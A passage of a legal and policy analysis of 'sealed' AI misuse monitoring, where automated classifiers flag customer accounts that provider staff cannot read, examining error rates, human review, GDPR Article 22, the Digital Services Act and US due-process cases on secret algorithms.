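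OpenAI publishes less. For the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases and 794 government requests for user data, but no number of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports EU complaints in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that these count warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions does not show how many accounts were lost. The EU report covers ChatGPT and other consumer services but not the API, which businesses such as the security firm would use to connect their own software.

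Much larger figures exist for social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest a decision with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed to them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, calculated from the largest platforms' own reports. The rate ranged from about 10% at YouTube to 94% at the online retailer SHEIN, which suggests that it depends heavily on what a service removes and who appeals.

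Outside bodies seem to find even more mistakes. Maynard found that 85% of their decisions in the same half-year went against the platform, but many such decisions are probably defaults, where the user won automatically because the platform did not send the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts defaults separately. This dispute body, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms, decided about 10,300 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 7,378 were defaults. When its staff did see the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases.

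*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, which Eder, Russo and colleagues wrote partly as staff of another dispute body, User Rights, shows a smaller gap. User Rights ruled against the platform in 84% of all its decisions and in 72% of those made after a substantive review.

| Whose decisions | Reversed | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 42,000 | 11.4 million bans | 0.4% |
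| Same | 42,000 | 398,000 appeals | 11% |
| Large platforms in the EU, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 17.7 million | 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome | 39% |
| Platforms before Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 9,092 | 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| Same, where staff saw the content | 1,714 | 2,907 decisions | 59% |
| Same, account suspensions where staff saw the content | About a third | Fewer than 150 decisions | 35% |

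The last row is closest to the security firm's situation, but it rests on very few cases. Users brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but the platforms hardly ever supplied the post that had led to the suspension. They sometimes said they could not find it or sent only the user's profile text. A provider with sealed monitoring would have to answer in much the same way every time, unless the customer supplied the records. A default win may also do little for the user, because platforms do not have to follow these bodies' decisions. According to Eder and colleagues, the outcome on Meta's platforms matched User Rights' view in only about 13% of cases.

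Meta's error rate for content removals depends on the denominator. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who wrote in January 2025 that "one to two out of every 10" of its content removals may have been mistakes. Meta has since reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. Both can be true, because the first figure is a share of removals and the second is a share of everything people post. Neither figure covers wrongly closed accounts. More than 25,500 people had signed a petition about those by early July 2025, and the complaints have continued. In September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost Facebook and Instagram accounts that went back as far as 20 years. She appealed and was told within minutes that her case was closed. She then paid for a subscription, expecting human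 support, but got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, because Meta has not said which rule she broke.

All these figures come from systems in which someone at the company could in principle look at what the user had done. Anthropic's latest totals end in June 2026, before either company had announced its sealed system.

### Whether human readers correct mistakes

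The example assumed that the reader cleared 90% of false flags. Anthropic says that a person looking at a flag "still adds value" but gives no figure. The Appeals Centre's results give some support to this claim, because its staff often reached a different conclusion from the platform after seeing the content. But they were independent of the platform and had a user's complaint to consider, unlike an employee working through a queue of alerts.

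Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, doubts that human reviewers provide much protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise automated decisions, and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting the blame for its errors onto the employee who approved them. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

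Many of the systems Green had in mind make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an official who doubts a prediction cannot look up the answer. Someone checking a flag about past conduct can read the conversation, which may settle the matter. This is a reason to expect more from human review of account restrictions than from the oversight Green criticises, provided the reviewer forms her own view.

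Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion against better evidence, shows that a human reader may not catch a wrong decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists could see the images and were trained to interpret them, but the least experienced assessed about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

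If the reader in the example cleared only half of the false flags, 500 innocent accounts would remain alongside the 90 guilty ones, and the share of correct flags would be 15% instead of 47%. The comparison with radiology is not exact, because a reviewer who finds that nine flags in ten are false may learn to distrust the classifier. She would then be more likely to dismiss a real attack than to confirm a false flag.

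A careful reviewer can also lack the fact that matters. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, he photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the images, a human reviewer confirmed the flag, and Google closed his account and reported him. Mark lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs. He appealed and explained the medical reason for the pictures, but Google refused to restore the account.

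The police, who obtained the contents of Mark's account with a warrant, concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the account stayed closed. Google told the newspaper that it stood by its decision. Its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found a video in the account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which they considered a problem too.

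The human reviewers in this case could see the evidence and had the power to reopen the account. They judged a medical photograph by its appearance, and the company did not have to reverse its decision when better-informed investigators disagreed. The same could happen to the security firm if a reviewer read all nine days of sessions and decided that the hospital group's letter looked forged. The value of the human review that sealed monitoring removes is therefore uncertain, but without a reader, nobody at the provider can notice even an obvious mistake.

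### What the provider no longer learns

Human readers also produce records of which flags were right. If a reader sorts the 1,095 flagged accounts in the example, the provider learns that the reader judged roughly nine in ten to be innocent. It also gets hundreds of cases labelled with the reader's answer, which it can use to measure the classifier and retrain it. Anthropic cited a similar benefit when it introduced its 30-day retention rule, saying the data would "help us identify and reduce false positives", according to the launch announcement quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also lists reducing false positives among the rule's purposes.

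OpenAI could measure and compare the accuracy of several models that classify content only because it had a "golden set" of examples whose correct labels it already knew. In a technical report of October 2025, it said that its internal model got every label right for 52% of these examples. The other 48% is not a false-flag rate, since a model failed an example if it was wrong about any one of several policies.

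Under sealed monitoring, the provider can count its alerts but cannot tell which are correct. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged customers appeal and show their records. The provider then knows of 50 mistakes, but it cannot distinguish the other 950 innocent customers from the 95 misusers, because none of them has sent anything. The 50 are also not a representative sample, since they had kept good records and were willing to show them, which a penetration tester may not be.

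The provider could still test its software on invented conversations, or on consumer accounts whose content its staff may read. These tests are useful, but they don't measure how often the software flags honest work at a bank or a security firm, where legitimate requests are different and misuse may be rarer. Under Anthropic's system, customers' own security teams could supply better labels because they can check the flags. However, Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a step in which they tell the company which flags were false. If they don't, the classifier could repeat the same mistake at one customer after another, with each security team treating it as an isolated case.

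## Whether European and British law requires a human who can see the evidence

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, and Britain has its own version. The GDPR's preamble gives refused credit applications and online recruitment as examples. Dutch courts have also applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated and to a user whose account X had hidden.

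Article 22 protects only natural persons, so the security firm cannot rely on it, but a freelance penetration tester with her own account could. Suppose she does the same nine days of work for the hospital group, the provider receives the same alert, "cyber misuse, high", and an employee approves the restriction after seeing only those three words.

### Decisions with a significant effect

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is the leading judgment on Article 22, and lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that the article applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

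Cutting off the freelancer is clearly a decision, since the court considered the word broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Terminating her account probably also has a legal effect, since the EU's data protection authorities listed cancelling a contract as an example in their revised guidelines of February 2018.

A temporary block or the loss of access to a single model is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, the classification depends on how strongly the measure affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long it lasts and whether it excludes them from something. A consumer who can't use a chatbot for an hour would probably have no claim, but a freelancer who loses her tools for a week in the middle of a job has a much stronger case.

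The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody invokes it. A provider therefore has to know, before it restricts an individual's account, whether its process has enough human involvement or falls under an exception.

### Whether approving a label makes the decision human

Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if a company adds an employee only for appearance and that employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. Oversight counts only if it comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers "all the relevant data". In similar guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the software's recommendation and to consider all available input data as well as other factors.

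The employee in the freelancer's case may have the authority and the competence, but she doesn't have the data. A regulator is unlikely to accept the argument that the ICO refers only to *available* data and the sessions are not available to staff, because that would reward a company for putting the data out of its own reach. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, is looser, and describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention". A short summary for the public does not override the guidelines, even if its wording, read on its own, might allow any click by an employee to count as intervention.

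The employee could still check how long the account had existed and whether the freelancer had passed a vetting programme, and she could ask for an explanation before restricting anything. If she did this and sometimes overruled the software, the provider could plausibly argue that she had made the decision, although she would not have considered the most relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a comparable process in April 2023, in a case described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged this. Uber said its employees had made the decisions, and a lower court had believed it. For three of the four drivers, the appeal court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber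 had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

Uber's reviewers may have had plenty of information, but the company lost because it did not prove this. A provider with sealed monitoring would be worse off on this point, because its own description of the system establishes that the reviewer could not read the sessions. Such a provider could still hear the customer before restricting the account, which Uber also failed to do. The judgment is persuasive but not binding outside the Netherlands. It is the closest precedent for a company that cuts somebody off after an automated system flags suspected wrongdoing.

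### When the alert is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case is more complicated because the company that calculated the score did not make the final decision. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly how it was calculated, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

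The CJEU rejected that division. According to the German court that had referred the case, an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that calculating the score is already a decision under Article 22 if the bank draws strongly on the score. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation of an automated decision because it had not taken one, and the bank could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

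The court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). For sealed monitoring, a court making a similar inquiry would look at what employees do with alerts. If they restrict 99 of every 100 accounts with a "high" alert, the alert effectively decides the case, but the provider has a much better defence if they dismiss 40 of the 100 after asking the customers for an explanation. The provider could record these outcomes without reading any conversations, and would be wise to do so.

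When a provider's own software alerts its own staff, a court may not need SCHUFA, because it can ask directly whether the staff's involvement was meaningful. The judgment is more useful when several companies divide the work, as on Amazon's platform, where Amazon runs the monitoring for Anthropic's models. It could also apply to a provider's customer, such as a bank that receives a Safety Case about an employee and suspends him without opening the conversations. The bank could have read them, but if its security team routinely acts on the alert alone, the human involvement is no more meaningful than at a provider that can't read the evidence.

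### Exceptions to the ban

A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

To rely on legal authorisation, the provider needs a law that allows the automated decision. The preamble mentions laws that allow such decisions to monitor fraud and "ensure the security and reliability of a service", but it does not itself authorise them. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, which can include large-scale cyberattacks. It looks like a weak basis because it does not expressly authorise automated account bans or set out safeguards for the people who lose their accounts.

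Consent is also a weak basis for automated restrictions. The provider could ask the freelancer to accept them when she signs up, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. If she cannot use the service without ticking the box, she can argue that she had no real choice. An employer cannot give explicit consent on its employees' behalf.

The remaining possible justification is the contract. The provider would argue that it must stop dangerous activity quickly, that it has promised not to read the customer's records, and that only software can do both. But the automation must be "necessary", and Turki reports that it can currently be relevant whether an equally effective human alternative was available. Providers do use human reviewers for other accounts. European regulators have also long held that a company can't make data processing necessary just by writing it into a contract.

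Still, the freelancer may have chosen the sealed service because nobody would read her clients' secrets, which gives the provider a better argument than a company that automates to save on wages. The strength of the argument also depends on the restriction. A provider may need to block an account within minutes if it thinks an attack is under way, but it has much less reason to terminate the account permanently without first asking the freelancer what she was doing.

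Article 22 also bars solely automated decisions based on sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Conversations with a chatbot often contain such information. If a patient asks detailed questions about his infection, and software treats his account of his symptoms as part of a pattern of biological misuse, the contract exception alone would not justify cutting off his access.

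### Intervention and explanation after the restriction

Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the freelancer has the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer at this stage should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds. This passage is the clearest support in European guidance for human review in the strict sense, though the guidelines are not legislation and a court could disagree with them.

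The intervention must come from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. If the provider restricts the freelancer's account to enforce its own policy, the provider seems to be the only plausible controller of that decision. A security team at one of its business customers could not intervene in the provider's place, even if the team had read the sessions carefully.

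She also needs to know what she is contesting. The CJEU dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated system had assessed her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company relied on trade secrecy. It sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

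The court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every computational step would be enough, because most people could not contest a decision on that basis. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The company also had to explain the difference between the favourable score it had sent her and the unfavourable one that had lost her the contract.

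The label "Cyber misuse, high" falls well short of this standard. The freelancer could not tell from it which sessions had counted against her, or whether a copy of the hospital group's letter among her prompts would have made a difference. The provider could describe in general how its software connects requests over several days, but to explain this alert, it would need the software to report, at least to the freelancer, which activity the alert was based on. OpenAI promises customers full alerts, which could contain this information. Sealing does not prevent such an explanation, because the software can send it to the customer without showing it to the provider's staff. A provider that gives everyone only a category and severity has no privacy reason to do so, although it may worry that more detail would help attackers.

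The court held that if a company claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

This procedure works for some of what a sealed provider hides. The provider can give a judge its detection thresholds or its definition of a severity level, and the judge can decide whether the freelancer should see them. But the procedure assumes that the provider has the information. The judge would have to ask the freelancer for the sessions themselves.

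### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some rights to companies as well as individuals, so it could in principle help the security firm. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to provide a statement of reasons when they suspend or terminate an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated tools, the rule and why the content breaks it, and how the user can seek redress.

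A provider could tell the security firm that its terms ban cyberattacks. It would struggle to explain why the content of the sessions broke that ban, since no employee has read it. Its best defence is that Article 17 requires reasons to be only as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. But the reasons must also be specific enough for the user to seek redress effectively, and a label covering nine days of work by three people probably isn't specific enough.

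Articles 20 and 21 go further, but apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent dispute body. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

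Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued X under both the DSA and the GDPR. In October 2023, X had made his account harder to find after its systems wrongly associated a post about the European Commission's proposal against child sexual abuse material with the abuse itself. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that X had not given him proper reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. It also found a breach of Article 12, which requires a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. In a separate judgment, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly because he used the account professionally, and that X owed him an explanation.

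The freelancer could cite this case with some confidence, since losing an account entirely is worse than having it hidden. However, X stores and publishes posts, and anyone at the company could have read the one that led to the restriction. A private conversation with a chatbot is different, but if the service saves it so that the user can return to it, the service is arguably hosting it, and Article 17 would then apply. Articles 20 and 21 probably would not, because a chat that only one person can read has not been spread to the public. A chatbot that a user builds and publishes for others is much closer to a post on X.

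Sealed business services are harder still to fit into the DSA. A service that stores nothing for the user, as with ZDR or customer-owned storage, is hard to call hosting. A provider that keeps encrypted logs does store something, but it does so to check for misuse, not at the customer's request. The API's absence from OpenAI's DSA report is consistent with this reading but doesn't settle it. Meta's Incognito Chat, which also stores nothing, would probably fall outside Article 17 too. Users therefore have a weaker claim to a statement of reasons when the provider holds less content.

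### The stricter rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter than either law. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform, such as a delivery rider. The platform cannot rely on the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to automate that decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

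The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems. These employees must have the training and authority to overrule the systems, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must give workers written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform generally has two weeks to answer.

Even this rule does not explicitly require the human to see the underlying evidence. A manager at a delivery company who clicks "approve" on a fraud score is literally a human taking a decision. Courts will probably demand more, given the Uber judgment and the directive's requirements for competence and authority, but the text is open to interpretation. In any case, the rule doesn't cover the freelancer, because she buys a tool from the AI provider and does not find her work through it.

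The directive shows that legislators can ban automated account suspensions outright when someone's income depends on the account. The freelancer's income may depend on her AI account as much as a rider's does on a delivery app. One difference is that she may be able to switch to another AI provider the same afternoon, although that would help her little if all of them used similar monitoring.

### Britain's new version

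The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved Britain in the opposite direction by replacing Article 22 of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with four new articles. The government brought most of the change into force in February 2026.

The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It requires decision-makers to consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the result. Under this wording, a decision should count as solely automated if an employee merely approves a label, but the article doesn't expressly require her to read the evidence. Under Article 22D, a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. A future government could therefore decide either way on whether reviewing only the label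 is meaningful involvement.

Significant automated decisions no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions unless they involve sensitive data. A provider can generally restrict the freelancer's account automatically, as long as it tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, the intervention must come from the controller.

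The Act lists recognised legitimate interests, including crime prevention, that justify using personal data without the usual balancing against the person's own interests. But Article 22B, which a provider could overlook, bans a solely automated significant decision if the decision-maker relies on this list, even partly. A company that used the list to justify its monitoring as crime prevention would therefore need meaningful human involvement before it restricted the freelancer. It could avoid this ban by relying on ordinary legitimate interests and doing the balancing.

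### The unfinished EU reform

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Researchers for the European Trade Union Institute, whose study Turki reports, applied this change to the deactivated Uber drivers and concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's legal position. A sealed provider would benefit in the same way, because the freelancer could no longer defeat the contract exception merely by showing that a human reviewer was possible.

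Member states resisted the rewrite. A compromise text that they discussed in February 2026 dropped it and left Article 22 unchanged, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* highlights the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but doesn't mention Article 22. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. The rewrite could still return, since noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and privacy tabled by members of the Parliament.

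The package also covers the GDPR's right of access, which may matter just as much to someone preparing an appeal. Drivers for Uber and Ola used that right to find out how automated systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could more easily refuse a request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The governments' February text would have allowed refusal where the company could demonstrate an "abusive intention". EDRi wants it made explicit that a request isn't abusive just because it is broad or exploratory. The freelancer's request would almost have to be exploratory, since she would be trying to find out what the alert was about.

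### Rights and records in different hands

Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, but the main sealed systems serve organisations. When the provider cuts off the security firm, the decision concerns a company, so the director cannot use the GDPR to demand human intervention on its behalf. The three testers are individuals, and the software processed what they typed. They could argue that the restriction significantly affects each of them, but the provider would answer that its decision concerned its customer and that their employer could give them other tools.

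A tester has a stronger claim if the provider acts against him personally. OpenAI can block the identifier of a single user of a customer's product, and a bank might suspend one employee after an alert. But the security firm controls its employee's session records, and it may not want to show them to anyone, especially if it suspects him too. The employee then lacks the evidence he needs to exercise his right to contest the decision, and the firm, which has the evidence, has no such right under Article 22.

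The table shows how the rules would probably apply to people in different situations. The freelancer is in the best position because she has the legal right and the records.

| | GDPR Article 22 | DSA Article 17 | DSA Articles 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer with saved chats | Yes, if the effect is significant | Probably | Probably not for private chats |
| Consumer in Incognito Chat | Doubtful for a short block | Probably not, since nothing is stored | No |
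| Freelancer with a sealed business account | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The security firm | No | Doubtful | No |
| One of the firm's testers | Only if the decision is about him | Doubtful | No |

The security firm therefore depends mainly on its contract. If it wants reasons for a restriction, time to respond and a person who will look at its records, it should negotiate for them before anything goes wrong. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a firm with three testers may have to accept the standard ones.

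### Whether sealing can satisfy Article 22

The best argument for compatibility is that Article 22 gives a person the right to *obtain* human intervention, which implies that she must ask for it. Where an exception applies, the provider may restrict the account automatically and bring in a human reader only if the customer objects. The freelancer can then send in her sessions and the hospital group's letter. The GDPR also requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, and it is reasonable to count fewer human readers as a gain for privacy. With review on request, the reader would open only the conversations of customers who wanted a review, rather than those of everyone the software flagged.

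Christakis made a similar proposal for consumer chatbots before Meta launched Incognito Chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* summarises his "Sealed Mode", which would rule out human review except in narrowly defined cases with the user's consent. An appeal is an obvious candidate for such an exception.

Opponents can reply that the freelancer has to give up her clients' confidentiality to exercise a right that the GDPR gives her without that condition. People who contest a decision usually have to reveal something, and someone who has been refused a loan may send the bank her payslips. But the bank already has the file on which it based the refusal, so its employee can find a mistake there even if the applicant sends nothing. If the freelancer sends nothing, human intervention would consist of a reviewer rereading the original three-word label.

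The GDPR also requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the rules, including the rule that personal data must be accurate. A record that the freelancer engaged in serious cyber misuse is personal data about her, and the provider cannot show that it is correct. The provider could answer that the record accurately states what the software reported. That may justify keeping the alert in a log, but it is a weak reason to end her contract after she has denied the accusation.

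The companies in these cases could all read the data. Uber had its drivers' records, X had Mekić's post and Dun & Bradstreet had CK's file, so the courts never had to decide what happens when the controller has nothing to re-examine. Under existing law, the better view is that the provider may temporarily block the freelancer's account because of an alert if it can show that the block was necessary for the contract, but that the employee's approval does not take the decision outside Article 22. Once the freelancer objects, someone with authority has to read whatever she is willing to show. If she has a good reason to withhold the sessions, such as a duty to her client, the provider should probably need more than the original alert to make the restriction permanent, because it bears the burden of proof.

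## What due process offers when evidence is secret

Due process is the principle that an authority must treat people fairly when it takes something important from them. The authority must tell the person what she is accused of and let her answer, and someone impartial must judge the answer. American courts have developed detailed rules on how much procedure is enough, and both American and European courts have dealt with governments that refuse to show their evidence.

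The security firm has no constitutional claim against its AI provider, because the US Constitution's due process clauses bind governments and the provider is a private company. A court might decide otherwise if officials had ordered the restriction, but none did. Due process is therefore only a standard for judging the provider's procedure. Any rights the firm can enforce have to come from contract or consumer law.

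Those rights may offer little protection. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* commits the company to reversing a decision if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may reassess" a decision in light of new information. An American court can hold a provider to its contract, and can usually expect it to use its discretion in good faith. But if the firm signed standard terms that allow suspension on suspicion, the firm would struggle to show that the provider acted in bad faith by following its own software. US law also bans deceptive commercial practices, which could matter if a provider advertised human review of appeals but nobody read the records. European and British rules against unfair standard terms mainly protect consumers, and the firm is a business.

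### Weighing the three factors

The usual starting point is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much procedure the government owed George Eldridge before it stopped his disability benefits. A state agency had sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. He disputed this in a letter, and the agency ended his benefits. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first.

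The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, largely because he already had many procedural protections. The agency had given him its reasons and a chance to review its evidence. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won. The decision was also mainly medical, so doctors' written reports could usually settle it.

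The security firm's private interest is access to a tool it needs for a job in progress. It may be able to switch to another AI service, and the Court counted other sources of help against Eldridge. But the firm cannot expect anything like the back payments available to Eldridge. If the hospital group cancels the contract while the account is restricted, restoring the account won't bring the contract back.

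The risk of error is high because honest testers and criminals ask similar questions. Asking the firm to explain its nine days of activity would take the provider almost no effort, and the firm would probably respond with the hospital group's letter, which is the best evidence on the disputed point. Having employees read every flagged conversation would take far more effort and would break the provider's promise of confidentiality to all its other customers.

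The provider has an interest in stopping an attack that could do serious harm within hours, often to people who have never used the service. This can justify a temporary block, but not weeks of delay once the firm has offered the letter, which an employee might check in an hour. A fair procedure on these facts would allow an immediate block if the alert suggested imminent danger, and otherwise a warning. Either way, the provider would have to say what the alert was about and deal with the reply quickly.

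The parties in Eldridge's case also argued about error rates. The reversal rate was 3.3% of all decisions or 58.6% of certain appealed ones, depending on what they counted. The gap between 0.4% and 11% in Anthropic's figures is similar. The judges did not treat the reversal rates as decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original procedure was bad.

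*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that this kind of weighing works badly for automated systems. Finding out how a program reaches its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit comes from all the wrong decisions that the investigation could correct. Suppose an investigation of the provider's classifier would cost $300,000 and the security firm has lost $20,000. The investigation would seem unjustified for the firm's case alone, but worthwhile if the same fault had cost 1,000 customers $5,000 each, a total of $5 million.

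Citron also warned that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, and that programmers change rules when they turn them into code. She wanted to replace part of the adversarial hearing with inquisitorial quality control, in which officials look for faults in the system themselves instead of waiting for an affected person to prove one. Her proposals include audit trails that record which rules produced a decision, software testing, and a requirement that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the software.

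Sealed monitoring doesn't rule out an audit trail or an explanation. The software could send the audit trail to the customer alone. Writing the explanation before closing an account would be awkward for the provider's employee but useful. She would have to say why she trusted the words "cyber misuse, high", and might have to admit that she did not know how often such alerts were wrong about security firms.

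### Two rulings on secret formulas

American courts have reached different results on scores that the affected person could not examine. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from one to ten. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this among his reasons for ruling out probation. The developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighed his history.

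The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed the sentence to stand. The trial judge had other reasons for it and said he would have imposed it without the score. Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how often the police had arrested him. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely remain in the community. It also required reports with COMPAS scores to include written warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

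The teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) did better before a federal district court in Texas. The district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS would not show its formula to the teachers or the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access than a teacher would get. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

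The judge relied on an earlier case, Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. The appeal court held that being able to cross-examine the laboratory's director was not enough. The Houston judge thought the teachers were in much the same position and let their due process claim go ahead. He let SAS keep its secrets, writing that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade ...".

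This was not a final judgment, and the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The teachers succeeded in arguing that they had no way to find a mistake in their scores. The judge rejected their separate argument that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational use, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools.

The two rulings can be reconciled because the score in Wisconsin supported a decision that had other grounds, while in Houston a low score could end a career. The security firm's position is closer to that of the teachers, since the alert is the provider's only ground for the restriction. The shared report in Loomis's case doesn't help the firm much either, because the provider's employee receives less information than the firm does.

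Unlike the air traffic controllers, the firm still has the sample, its nine days of session records, although it does not have the test. The provider could rerun its software on records the firm supplied, once unchanged and once with the hospital group's letter added. If the alert disappeared the second time, the firm would have a strong argument. If the alert remained, that would show only that the software was consistent, and a person would still have to decide whether the letter was genuine.

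Even the sample may be incomplete. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that call for wider monitoring. If the software flagged the firm partly because its questions resembled another customer's, some of the evidence would be in that customer's records. The firm would then be in the same position as the Houston teachers, whose scores depended on the results of students they had never taught.

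### Secret files and the no-fly list

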